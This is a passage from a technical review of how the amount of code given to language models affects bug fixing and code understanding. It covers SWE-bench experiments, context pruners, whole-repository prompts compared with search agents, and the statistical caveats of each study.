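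Models can now read much longer inputs before their accuracy drops seriously. A small 2024 model scored close to chance on MMLU at 30,000 tokens. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on a harder kind of task at 256,000 tokens, enough for about 26,000 to 34,000 lines of code. Its score still fell 11.7 points between 256,000 and a million tokens, about two thirds of the 17.8 points that Opus 4.8 lost.

Hong and colleagues point out that a longer GraphWalks prompt also contains a larger network, which makes the task harder. The 11.7 points are therefore best read as an upper limit on how much length alone lowered Mythos 5's score over that range.

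Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the Parents task at a million tokens, so it could list the direct links to a code almost perfectly across its whole window. This is much like listing the places that call a function. The model did worse when it had to follow links through several steps, as a programmer does when tracing a wrong date back from an invoice. Finding text that matches a known name was therefore a small part of the problem at that length. Near-matches may be a larger part, as they may have been for Gemini 3 Flash in the million-token test by Gollapudi and colleagues.

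Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which are all newer than Mythos 5, may well have smaller losses. But some of the most prominent evaluations no longer isolate the effect of length. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports only one test, ProgramBench, which gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation and requires it to write source code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. Artificial Analysis's current index of nine tests includes neither GraphWalks nor MRCR, which requires a model to pick out one of several nearly identical requests from a long conversation.

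ProgramBench is closer to real work, and some of its runs filled the whole million-token window. These runs are good evidence that a current model can stay productive in a very long context. ProgramBench does not measure how much the length hurt performance, because the same agent did not attempt the same task with a shorter context. Harder programs probably also led to longer runs.

Anthropic compared a single agent with a lead agent that could hand parts of the job to subagents. The version with subagents reached the highest final score. Smaller contexts may have helped, but the subagents also added more tokens and more working capacity, either of which could explain the result.

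These scores suggest that, in the small repository of 10,000 lines (up to 100,000 tokens), a leading model of late 2026 would rarely miss a function it could identify by name. Errors are more likely when the input nearly fills the context window, particularly if the answer depends on several steps through similar code.

### What the tests leave out about code

Nearly all these experiments deliberately use useless filler. Essays and whitespace cannot help a model add up variables, so the tests measure the harm from extra text and can hardly measure any benefit. But code that seems irrelevant to a repair may still show how the project names things, handles errors or stores its settings. A fair test of whether to read everything has to include extra material that is sometimes useful.

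Code also refers to other code by exact name. The export file includes the names of the function it calls and that function's module, so a model can match the names to find the function. A planted fact about writing advice has no such link, so tests that use one may exaggerate how hard it is to find the right part of a repository. Matching doesn't work for names that a program assembles as it runs.

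Hong and colleagues describe a test called Latent List, in which a model works out the result of a fixed number of operations on a Python list while the researchers pad the input. Padding with extra operations that cancelled each other out hurt performance more than padding with print statements, though neither changed the answer. Code in a repository often uses the same variables as a bug without causing it, so tests that pad the input with whitespace or essays probably understate the harm from irrelevant code.

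Most of the tests also have a known answer in a known place, whereas a programmer who fixes core/clock.py doesn't know at the start how many files need to change. Checking that no other function makes the same mistake is a different task from either, because there is no passage to find. Hong and colleagues cite a similar benchmark, AbsenceBench, which asks models to notice that text is missing. Performance on it also fell as inputs grew, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to confirm that something is absent by loading the whole repository.

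Finally, the models in the controlled tests could not use tools to work out or check their answers. An agent given a GraphWalks problem could write a short program to follow the links and would get the right answer at any length the program could handle.

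## Bug-fixing experiments that vary how much code is supplied

Bug-fixing experiments reflect the choice between reading a whole codebase and searching it more closely than tests that add useless filler do, because extra code in a repair task may help, mislead or have no effect. Most of these experiments use SWE-bench.

### How SWE-bench sets and marks a task

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported problem and changed the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after each change and kept only those changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

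For each task, the model gets the text of the report, which averages 195 words, and code from the repository as it was before the repair. It does not get the tests used to check its patch. A script applies the patch and runs the tests that the repair should fix, as well as those that already passed and should still pass (a median of 51). If any test fails, the bug counts as unresolved. If the Auckland bug were a SWE-bench task, a patch that added a day to every Auckland invoice might pass a test on morning invoices and fail one on afternoon invoices.

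The repositories average 438,000 lines, or 3.3 to 4.4 million tokens, even without their tests, so researchers have to choose which code to supply in almost every experiment. The human-written fixes change an average of 33 lines across 1.7 files. Many later studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people checked for clear descriptions and reliable tests.

### More retrieved files, fewer repairs

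Jimenez and colleagues' own experiments are now dated, since their best model resolved fewer than one bug in ten. They ranked files with BM25, a word-matching search method, and filled each prompt with the top files up to a limit. The models then wrote a patch in one attempt.

| Prompt limit | Share of the files to edit that BM25 supplied | Claude 2 resolve rate | SWE-Llama 13b resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
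| 13,000 tokens | 29.6% | 1.96% | 0.70% |
| 27,000 tokens | 44.4% | 1.87% | 0.48% |
| 50,000 tokens | 51.1% | 1.22% | 0.00% |

The longer prompts contained the right files much more often, yet the models fixed fewer bugs. Claude 2's repairs fell from about 45 to 28. SWE-Llama's fell to zero, but this is weaker evidence that longer prompts reduce accuracy, because the researchers had trained it, unlike Claude 2, on prompts that held only the files to edit. It had learned to change every file it received, and most files in the longer prompts were irrelevant.

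The researchers also gave the models only the files that the human repair had changed, and Claude 2 resolved 4.80% of the bugs. When they cut those files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, it resolved 5.93%, or 26 more bugs. The prompts for a few of those 26 had probably been too long before, since Claude 2 produced about 100 more patches with the shortened files. GPT-4's rate rose from 1.74% to 3.40%, although the first figure comes from a quarter of the tasks.

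Shortening the files this way also reveals where to make the edit. A model that receives 31 lines around the faulty statement no longer has to find it among thousands, so the gain reflects both the shorter input and the hint. Several later studies have the same problem.

### How much of a file an agent should see

One early experiment is directly relevant to the demand that an agent read each file in full before editing it. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) varied how many lines of a file their coding agent's viewer displayed at once. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent resolved 43 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite (14.3%) when the viewer showed 30 lines, 54 (18.0%) when it showed 100 lines and 38 (12.7%) when it showed the whole file.

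Two other changes to the agent also suggest that it does better when given less text. It resolved 18.0% of the bugs when it kept only its last five tool results in full and shortened the older ones to a line each, but 15.0% when it kept everything. It also resolved 18.0% with a search tool that listed matches in brief, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool. When the search tool instead displayed matches one at a time, the agent paged through every match and resolved only 12.0%.

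In some of these losses, the agent may simply have run out of money or space in its context window, rather than become confused. Each task had a budget of $4, and an agent that spent it had to submit whatever edits it had made. One file that Yang and colleagues use as an illustration has 3,093 lines, or 23,000 to 31,000 tokens, up to a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's context window. The viewer displays the file again after every edit, so an agent working on such a file with the whole-file setting could reach either limit before it finished. With a sample of only 300 bugs, a gap of 16 is suggestive, but a gap of 11 could easily be chance.

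For a 2026 agent with a million-token window, the result is therefore weak evidence against reading a file in full before changing it, but better evidence against displaying the same file repeatedly.

### Needed files guaranteed, length added

BM25 often missed the right file, so the 2023 experiments did not separate the effects of missing code from those of surplus code. Two later studies removed the problem of missing code by always including the files to edit.

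*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) put those files in the prompt and added random files from the same repository until the prompt reached a set length between 32,000 and a million tokens. Each model wrote one patch per bug, and the researchers ran the project's tests on it. Each length had 100 bugs, so the figures below are both counts and percentages.

| Model | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
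|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 6 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 10 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

As the supplied code grew to 256,000 tokens, the number of bugs Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) fixed fell by 90%. The number Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) fixed did not fall over the same range, but it dropped by half at 512,000 tokens and fell further at one million.

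The drop from 24 to 7 is too large to be chance, but length may not be the only cause, because each column has a different set of bugs. A million-token prompt can come only from a large repository, and bugs in large repositories may be harder to fix. The longest prompts also came from seven projects, while the shortest came from 12. A cleaner design would have given each model the same 100 bugs at every length.

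GPT-4.1's results cannot show an effect of length, because the model failed almost every time. Poor understanding of code is an unlikely reason, since GPT-4.1 outscored GPT-4o on two of the three comparable sets of questions about code in the same benchmark. The model had to write a patch with exact line numbers, and this format may have been the obstacle.

Accuracy on those questions followed a very different pattern. The models received an entire repository and a four-way multiple-choice question drawn from a discussion among its users. GPT-4.1 answered 72.6% correctly at 32,000 tokens and 80.0% at a million, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 75.2% to 69.8%. Two other models dropped steeply at their longest input. Jamba 1.5 Large fell from 72.8% at 128,000 tokens to 54.2% at 256,000, and Qwen2.5 14B fell from 70.2% at 512,000 to 40.0% at a million. The repositories differed between lengths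 here as well. Still, a model that can pick the right answer out of four after reading a million tokens may be unable to write a working patch from the same amount of code.

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and built a 64,000-token prompt for each. They ranked pieces of code with BM25, then added any needed files it had missed. With these prompts, GPT-5-nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, resolved none of the bugs, and Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, resolved 7%. GPT-5-nano resolved 31% of the same tasks when it worked as an agent with only a command line.

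Context length may not fully explain the gap between 0 and 31%, because an agent, unlike a single-shot model, can also run the code, read the error and try again. Raju and colleagues did not test single-shot prompts of, say, 10,000 tokens, so their results cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of having only one attempt. *SWE-Bench 5G* (2026), a benchmark of faults in telecom software, shows how much a limit of one attempt can reduce the number of bugs fixed. Qwen3.5-Flash diagnosed more than 90% of the bugs correctly in a single turn but resolved none of them. With up to five turns and feedback, it resolved about 10%.

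Results from small models are also a poor guide to how large models perform. Jiang and colleagues got much higher single-shot scores using stronger models and far longer prompts.

### When the patch fails because of its format

Many of the failed patches in Raju and colleagues' study were malformed. In the standard format, each block of changes starts with a header that gives the line where the block begins and the number of lines it covers before and after the change. In the example they print, GPT-5-nano's header lists 26 lines before the change and 37 after, more than the patch contains. The program that applies patches will reject such a block even if the fix is correct.

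Counting lines correctly has little to do with understanding a bug, and other researchers have worked around models' counting errors. Jimenez and colleagues used a script that recalculated incorrect patch headers where it could. When the prompt contained only the files to edit, 360 of the 1,441 Claude 2 patches that applied had needed this correction. In early tests for *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) found that seven of nine patches written directly by a model would not apply. He had the model quote the lines to replace and write the new ones, and used a script to write the headers.

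Other patches failed for reasons unrelated to format, such as changing files that did not exist in the repository. A longer prompt may well make invented file names and wrong line numbers more likely, but measuring by how much would require a comparison with short prompts.

### Why failed agent runs are longer

Raju and colleagues also measured how many tokens accumulated in the agents' runs. The average run stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens for both GPT-5-nano, which passed 31 tasks and failed 69, and DeepSeek-R1-0528, which passed 30 and failed 69. For both models, failed runs were longer than successful ones. A third model, Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

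This does not prove that long contexts cause failures, because harder bugs take more searching and more attempts and are also less likely to be fixed. Failure can also lengthen the context, since an agent stops when its tests pass but keeps adding output while they fail. Yang and colleagues had already noticed in 2024 that failed runs were longer. Their agent's successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while its unsuccessful runs averaged 21.

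Raju and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell the two explanations apart. To do so, they would have to artificially lengthen the context on some runs of a task and not on others. Their token counts do show that these agents solved SWE-bench tasks without using long contexts, so a high score on the benchmark is not evidence that a model can reason over a whole repository at once.

### When the place to edit is known

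Sam-Bodden's experiment, from July 2026, holds more constant than any of the others. To separate finding the code from acting on it, he drew every prompt from the same files, the ones the human repair had changed, and varied only how he presented them. The tasks were the 71 in SWE-bench Verified whose repairs changed at least two files, except one whose official repair failed its own tests. He used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single shot, with up to two more attempts if its edits did not match the file.

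In the first version, the model received the complete files. In the second, it received the full functions to edit and an outline of everything else, with class structures and function signatures but no bodies. The third version included the functions to edit and omitted all others. Both shortened versions kept code outside any function. Before running the model, Sam-Bodden checked that each version contained enough information to write every line of the human repair.

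| Version | Average tokens | Bugs resolved (of 70) | Tokens per bug resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 25,426 | 19 | 93,700 |
| Code to edit, with outlines of the rest | 8,629 | 23 | 26,300 |
| Code to edit only | 6,876 | 25 | 19,300 |

He had recorded a prediction in advance that the outlines would help, but they did not. The version with outlines resolved four bugs that the barest version missed, and missed six that the barest version resolved. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in four.

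The comparison with whole files comes closer to showing a difference. Seven bugs were resolved with the barest version but not with whole files, and only one bug showed the reverse. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and Sam-Bodden does not claim it is significant. He is right to be careful, because both shortened versions also reveal where to make the edit, as the shortened files did in 2023, and the whole files do not.

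He then reran the barest version with identical prompts, at a setting meant to make the output repeatable. It resolved 23 bugs instead of 25, and six of the 70 outcomes changed. About 9% of results on this benchmark may therefore flip between identical runs, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences throughout this field. The second run also served as the baseline for another addition, a list of the calls that the edited functions make, averaging 215 tokens. With the list, the model resolved 26 bugs instead of 23. An increase is expected if information about connected code helps, but this one is well within the noise.

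The results suggest that supplying whole files, which totaled 25,000 tokens, made no measurable difference to whether the tests passed, although it used about three times as many tokens. Passing the tests is a narrow standard, however. A programmer might read the rest of a file to match its style or avoid duplicating a helper function, and SWE-bench measures neither.

Replacing the code with a description of it gave much worse results. Sam-Bodden took 15 classes from three open-source projects and wrote three questions about how each class behaves, based on the project's own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered the questions using different versions of each class.

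| What the model read | Average tokens | Correct answers (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1,124 | 27 |
| Signatures and documentation | 212 | 6 |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 165 | 4 |
| Summary by a small Qwen model | 180 | 4 |

Replacing the source with a summary never turned a wrong answer into a correct one. The stronger model's summaries were no more useful than the small model's, so the loss came from summarising at that length, not from poor writing. Longer summaries, or ones written with knowledge of the question, might work better.

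This result matters for partitioned reading, in which subagents read the code and pass on summaries. Summarising 100,000 tokens of code in 2,000 compresses it 50 to 1. Sam-Bodden's summaries compressed the code less than 7 to 1 and still lost most of what a person would need to predict its behaviour. A lead agent can perhaps use such summaries to decide where to look, but it should open the source before it edits anything or makes a claim about what the code does. The same applies to an agent that has compacted its history and has only its own summary of core/clock.py left.

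### Trimming what an agent reads

An agent does not know in advance which functions it will edit, so it cannot use Sam-Bodden's shortened files. It can instead use a pruner, a program that removes lines judged irrelevant from each file before the agent receives the file. *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 76% of its tokens on reading files and search results, about 12% on running code, and about 12% on editing it.

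With SWE-Pruner, an agent requesting a file can include a question, such as how the code handles authentication. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters then scores each line for relevance to the question and returns only the lines that score well. If the agent doesn't include a question, it gets the whole file.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Pruning for Coding Agents via Multi-Rubric Latent Reasoning*, argue that pruning by a single score of this kind removes lines that look irrelevant but that other code depends on. An import statement or class header may have nothing to do with authentication, yet the function that handles authentication makes no sense without it. Their pruner, LaMR, scores relevance and dependency separately, then restores headers and definitions that the remaining lines need. Both groups tested their pruners on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

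| Agent's model | Pruner | Bugs resolved (of 500) | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 353 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Pruner | 360 | −23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LaMR | 359 | −30.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | None | 277 | – |
| GLM-4.6 | SWE-Pruner | 283 | −38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 378 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-Pruner | 383 | +6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | LaMR | 380 | −3.0% |

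Every pruned agent resolved more bugs than the unpruned one, but by seven at most. If 9% of outcomes flip between identical runs, 45 of the 500 would change, and the totals would often differ by six or seven by chance. The two papers are also less independent than they seem. Wang, Li and colleagues say they re-ran SWE-Pruner, but their Sonnet 4.5 figures for it and for the unpruned agent are identical to the earlier paper's. The results support the modest claim that an agent could lose a quarter or more of its tokens without resolving noticeably fewer bugs.

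SWE-Pruner increased token use with the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6. Without the pruner, Opus 4.6 already used about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.5 (467,000 per task compared with 911,000), so there was less to remove. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the pruner removed lines the model needed, so it had to read files again. This is plausible but doesn't fit very well with the agent taking fewer steps with the pruner (26.8 instead of 30.9). On questions about three other repositories, SWE-Pruner increased Opus 4.6's token use every time, by 1% to 22%. If newer models read even more selectively, an outside pruner may be of little use to them.

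Cruder ways of shortening the code led to fewer repairs. On 50 of the tasks, Wang, Shi and colleagues' agent resolved 62% without pruning and 64% with it, a difference of one bug. The rate fell to 54% with a method that deletes individual tokens, and also with one that compresses code by its structure. Having a model summarise what the agent read gave 56%, and keeping only the pieces of code whose embeddings were closest to the request gave 50%. The sample is small, so the ranking among these four methods is uncertain, but each resolved three to six fewer bugs than the unpruned agent.

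### Misleading text, idle text and missing text

The clearest harm in these experiments came from text that pointed to the wrong place. *SHERLOC* (2026) describes a tool that investigates a bug and passes its findings to a repair agent. When the researchers gave agents findings from other tasks, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified fell in nine of ten combinations of model and agent. It fell from 74.4% to 61.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 44.7% to 40.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. With findings about the right bug, the Qwen model's rate rose to 54.0%.

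The number of surplus tokens is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. MiniMax-M2.5 lost more than 13 points when it was given a short report about the wrong bug, which barely lengthened the context. Sam-Bodden's whole files added nearly 19,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant code and caused no loss that he could distinguish from noise.

Models also did badly with very long single-shot prompts, although LongCodeBench used different bugs at different prompt lengths, so length may not be the only cause. All of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed at least as many bugs with eight times as much code as in the shortest prompt, and a leading model of late 2026 may handle even more.

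Missing code caused failures that careful use of the remaining text could not fix. *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution* (2026) explains why tools that keep whatever resembles the bug report often remove code the repair needs. A correct patch needs what the paper calls fix ingredients, such as a variable name, an expression or a type defined elsewhere. To repair core/clock.py, a model might need to know that each office record has a field called tz_name, but the line that defines this field resembles neither the complaint about invoices nor the faulty conversion. To train a better compressor, the researchers removed code from successful prompts piece by piece until every remaining piece was necessary for the repair. Their compressor reduced cost and raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified.

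*Skip the Compressor* (October 2026) argues against trimming code inside files and reports that agents fix more bugs when they choose whole files. Before generating any patches, the researchers predicted the resolve rate from how many of the lines changed in the human repair were in the context and how completely each was preserved. For GPT-5.6 with code trimmed by SWE-Pruner, they predicted 40.4% and observed 41.7%. The method was less accurate for another tool, SweRank, where its predictions were 5.3 and 7.5 points too low. It also relies on knowing the human repair, so an agent cannot use it to decide what to read. But it explains why a whole file is a sensible unit, because an agent that keeps all of the right file cannot lose the line that needs to change.

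Whether surplus code helps or hurts can depend on the task, even with the same model and pruner. Both pruning teams tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from 2024, on LongCodeBench questions and on 500 tasks that require completing a Python file.

| Code supplied | Questions answered correctly | Completions that matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 13.5% |
| All of it | 54.1% | 40.5% |
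| Trimmed by SWE-Pruner | 58.7 to 59.5% | 31.0 to 31.5% |
| Trimmed by LaMR | 60.0 to 61.3% | 34.5 to 35.5% |

Trimming the supplied code made the model better at answering questions but worse at continuing code. Continuing a file requires knowing the names and conventions used in the surrounding lines, and a pruner that selects code for its relevance to a question may remove them. Real repairs involve both answering questions about code and continuing it.

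In the first row, the model was given no code and still answered 38.4% of the four-way questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing. It did so even though Rando and colleagues had already discarded the questions that GPT-4 could answer without the repository. Popular open-source projects are often in models' training data, so models can sometimes fill in what a pruner or a poor search leaves out. They cannot do that for a company's private billing code, so missing a file there is likely to reduce accuracy more than any of these experiments suggest.

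## Whole repositories in the prompt compared with agents that search

A team whose code fits into one prompt can either load it all or let an agent search it. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) compared these options on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and their results are the best direct evidence for loading everything. They gave Google's Gemini models as much of each repository as the context window could hold and asked for a fix in a single response. They compared this method with Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps to narrow the search to a few files and then writes patches, and CodeAct, an agent from the OpenHands project that chooses its own actions, up to 60 per task.

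| Model | Repository in the prompt | Agentless | CodeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 45.2% | 58.0% |

With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the long prompt resolved 30 more bugs than Agentless, which Jiang and colleagues report as a statistically significant difference. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, it resolved 15 more than Agentless and 22 more than CodeAct. For that model, they claim significance only on a looser measure, which counts a bug as resolved if any of eight patches works (60.2% against 54.0%). A rerun would usually change the result by fewer than 15 bugs, but the lead might not hold on a different set of bugs.

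### How much of the repository the model received

Even a window of two million tokens was too small for the repository in 394 of the 500 tasks. The researchers removed comments, documentation strings, test files and all non-Python files, after which 85% of the tasks fitted. For the rest, the model ranked the files by likely relevance, using only the bug report and the folder and file names. A script then added files in that order until the prompt was full. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a window half as large, and the trimmed prompts averaged 1.4 million tokens, so that model must have relied on the ranking much more often.

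The ranking is itself a crude search. Its recall of the files that needed editing was 98.8%, largely because a prompt that large can hold so many files. Gemini's training data may also have included popular projects such as Django.

Trimming also removed many of the distant settings files, which are one reason to read the whole codebase. The prompts contained only Python, and projects often keep settings in formats such as YAML. If the billing software stored the Auckland office's time zone in a YAML file, a model given this kind of "whole repository" would not have received it.

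Removing comments and documentation strings from the prompt did not hurt the results. On a random sample of 100 tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro resolved 27 with them and 32 without them. The difference is small, but the number of tasks for which at least one of eight patches worked also rose, from 41 to 50.

### How strong the rival agents were

Agentless was built for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Jiang and colleagues first ran it on Gemini 1.5 Pro, it resolved 11.0% of the bugs because it repeatedly parsed the model's output incorrectly. After they adapted it, it resolved 32.0%. They don't report adapting CodeAct, which resolved 30.0% with GPT-4o and 18.8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The long prompt's 19-point lead over CodeAct is therefore probably due more to a poor match between CodeAct and Gemini than to a weakness of searching.

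The long-prompt method also wrote eight patches for each bug, ran tests on them and submitted the one that won a majority vote. Agentless had the same advantage, but CodeAct submitted the result of one run. This difference matters less for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which resolved 51 of the 100 sampled bugs without the selection step. CodeAct's scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are published figures that the researchers did not reproduce, so its settings may have differed.

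An agent, CodeAct with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the highest score in the comparison. It resolved 58.0%, about seven points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the repository in its prompt. Claude was better at programming than Gemini but had a shorter context window, so Jiang and colleagues combined the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro read the trimmed repository and named six files, and Claude used those files to write the repair. Together they resolved 48.6%, more than Agentless with Claude but 9.4 points less than CodeAct with Claude.

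Reading the code helped Gemini find the right files. When each method chose six files per task, Gemini made 75 errors across the 500 tasks, compared with 88 for Agentless, and voting over eight readings cut Gemini's errors to 62. CodeAct's lead must therefore come at least partly from something other than finding the right files, most likely an agent's ability to run the code and correct its own mistakes.

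### Position and length in real code

The same study tested whether the position of the relevant files affects bug fixing, which tests using planted facts and Wikipedia passages could not show. With one-million-token prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro resolved 32% of bugs when the files to edit came first, 26% when they came last and 28% when their position was random. Jiang and colleagues conclude that position has a significant effect and that the most relevant files should go first.

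The samples are too small to support that conclusion. For a score near 30% on 100 tasks, the standard error is about 4.6 points, and for the difference between two such scores it is about 6.5 points if the samples are independent. Using the same tasks each time would reduce it somewhat, but chance could still easily produce a six-point gap. The study also seems to include an accidental repeat, a separate experiment with the same model, the same prompt length and the files to edit again at the front. It resolved 31% of tasks instead of 32%. The share of bugs fixed by at least one of eight patches differed by three points, 47% against 50%. Putting likely files first has no downside, so it is still a reasonable habit.

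That separate experiment is a better test of length because it used the same bugs at every prompt length, which LongCodeBench did not. Jiang and colleagues kept the files to edit at the front of the prompt and added the others in order of relevance. As the prompt grew from 100,000 tokens to a million, Gemini 1.5 Pro's resolve rate fell from 39% to 31%. Performance also fell with length in nearly every other test, although a difference of eight bugs in 100 is again close to the noise.

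Even in the study most favourable to giving the model the whole codebase, the model did best with the smallest amount of code. But a team could not simply copy the 100,000-token version, because the researchers already knew which files to include.

### Why one model scored both 51% and 7%

These scores look incompatible with other single-shot results. Given a million tokens of code, Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 7% of the bugs in LongCodeBench, and Gemini 2 Flash resolved 2%. In the long-prompt experiment, without patch selection, the same two models resolved 51% and 24%. The two papers share a senior author, Tatsunori Hashimoto, and came out in the same month.

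Much of the gap between 51% and 7% is not due to prompt length. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved only 23% of the LongCodeBench bugs even at 32,000 tokens, a short input by 2025 standards, so 28 of the 44 points were present before the prompt became long. LongCodeBench may have harder bugs, but two differences in method probably matter too.

The two studies used different edit formats and instructions. LongCodeBench required a patch with exact line numbers, while Jiang and colleagues let the model quote the lines to be replaced and write the new ones underneath. LongCodeBench's prompt described only the task and the output format. Jiang and colleagues had the model explain where the fault was likely to be, copy out the relevant code, and reason about the repair before writing the patch.

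In the sample of 100 tasks, removing the step-by-step reasoning from these instructions cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 32% to 9%. Every other change had a much smaller effect. Leaving out the copying step lowered the score to 28%, and leaving out an index of the files lowered it to 27%. The copying step resembles the remedy that Du and colleagues tested, which also helped a large model only modestly. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask it to, so the lack of these instructions in LongCodeBench probably lowered its score less than it would have lowered its predecessor's.

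Model strength helps explain other low scores, including those of the small models that Raju and colleagues tested. Even MiniMax-Text-001, the weakest model in the long-prompt experiment, resolved 15%. A single-digit score for a long prompt may therefore reflect the patch format or the instructions, so it isn't good evidence of the limit of what a model can do with a repository in its context.

### Rebuilding a missing file

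Bug reports often name the faulty feature, which helps a search. *RECUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) tests models without that help. The researchers removed the imports and function bodies from one Python file in a working project and asked a model to write the missing code. They kept the function names, parameters and any documentation strings. More than half of the target files had no documentation, so the model often had to work out what a function should do from the code around it.

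If the missing file were core/clock.py, a model could learn from billing/export.py that the conversion function receives a local time and that the caller takes a date from the result. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 10,785 tests based on how the rest of each project uses the target files, and the researchers checked that the original code passed them. The benchmark has 366 target files from 20 popular repositories, all created after January 2025 to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training.

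In the full-context version, the model received all the code in one prompt. The plain agent explored the same code with ordinary command-line tools. The guided agent could also query an automatically generated map of which functions call, import or inherit from which others. The table gives the share of files that passed every test.

| Model | Context window | Full context | Plain agent | Guided agent |
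|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small | 131,000 tokens | 21.76% | 23.82% | 25.76% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 256,000 tokens | 25.34% | 25.76% | 28.45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 400,000 tokens | 33.43% | 31.22% | 38.78% |

Hong, Ascoli and Choi infer that plain searching helps models with small context windows and that the advantage disappears, and can reverse, as windows grow. The figures fit that account but hardly establish it, because the three models differ in much more than window size. As a plain agent, GPT-5 Mini loses only about eight files and Devstral gains only about seven, so it is safer to call all three comparisons ties.

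The guided agent's lead is more convincing, because it beat both alternatives with every model. With GPT-5 Mini, it led full context by about 20 files and the plain agent by 27. GPT-5 Mini as a guided agent also matched the larger GPT-5, which passed 37.57% with full context. The researchers did not test GPT-5 as an agent.

In this benchmark, "full context" means much less than a whole repository. The researchers went through each project by hand and picked out groups of files that together perform one function. The prompts averaged 71,000 tokens, including documentation and descriptions of the packages the project uses, and none exceeded 111,000. A person had therefore already done the hardest part of the search for every version. The results show how well models use about 71,000 well-chosen tokens, but they are not evidence for loading a million tokens.

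### What the map of callers contributed

The researchers built the map because of a pattern in the plain agents' records. For each run, they measured caller coverage, the share of the files calling the target's functions that the agent had opened. Across all tasks, caller coverage had almost no correlation with the share of tests passed (0.01 for GPT-5 Mini and −0.11 for Qwen3-Coder, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). When they split the tasks into four levels of difficulty, they found a clear correlation, about 0.4 for both models, only in the second-hardest group.

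A plausible explanation is that the function's name and parameters are enough for easy tasks, the model fails the hardest tasks whatever it reads, and seeing how other code uses the function helps only with the tasks in between. With eight groups, one significant result could easily be luck, but chance would rarely produce significant results at the same difficulty level in both models.

The follow-up is weaker than it looks because the researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty using the plain agent's own results. With the map, agents opened more callers at every level of difficulty, and complete passes rose most on the tasks where the plain agent had done worst. But some tasks were in the hardest group only because the plain agent had bad luck, so even a rerun with no new tools would show improvement there and slight losses among the easiest tasks.

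Besides the list of callers, the guided agent had tools that showed class hierarchies, neighbouring files and files with a similar structure, and its instructions required a syntax check before it submitted anything. A file with a syntax error fails every test, so the check alone may have prevented some failures. No version of the experiment added only the caller list, so the list's share of the gain is unknown.

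The list of calls that Sam-Bodden added to his prompts also brought a small gain, though it was within the noise. A map takes little compute to build, since a program can make one for the whole repository without a language model reading any of it. But like a text search, it misses names assembled at run time.

### Questions about a repository

In three other comparisons, models answered questions instead of writing code. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) used multiple-choice questions about repositories of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. They ran the same coding agents with the repository either pasted into the prompt or placed in a file the agents could search.

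| Agent and model | Repository in the prompt | Repository in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.1 | 12% | 62% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 18% | 64% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder 480B | 12% | 40% |

The scores in the middle column are too low to measure understanding, since guessing among four options would give 25%. The researchers note that these runs sometimes hit the input limit, and many must have ended without a usable answer. The large gap in the table mainly reflects repositories that were too big for the context window.

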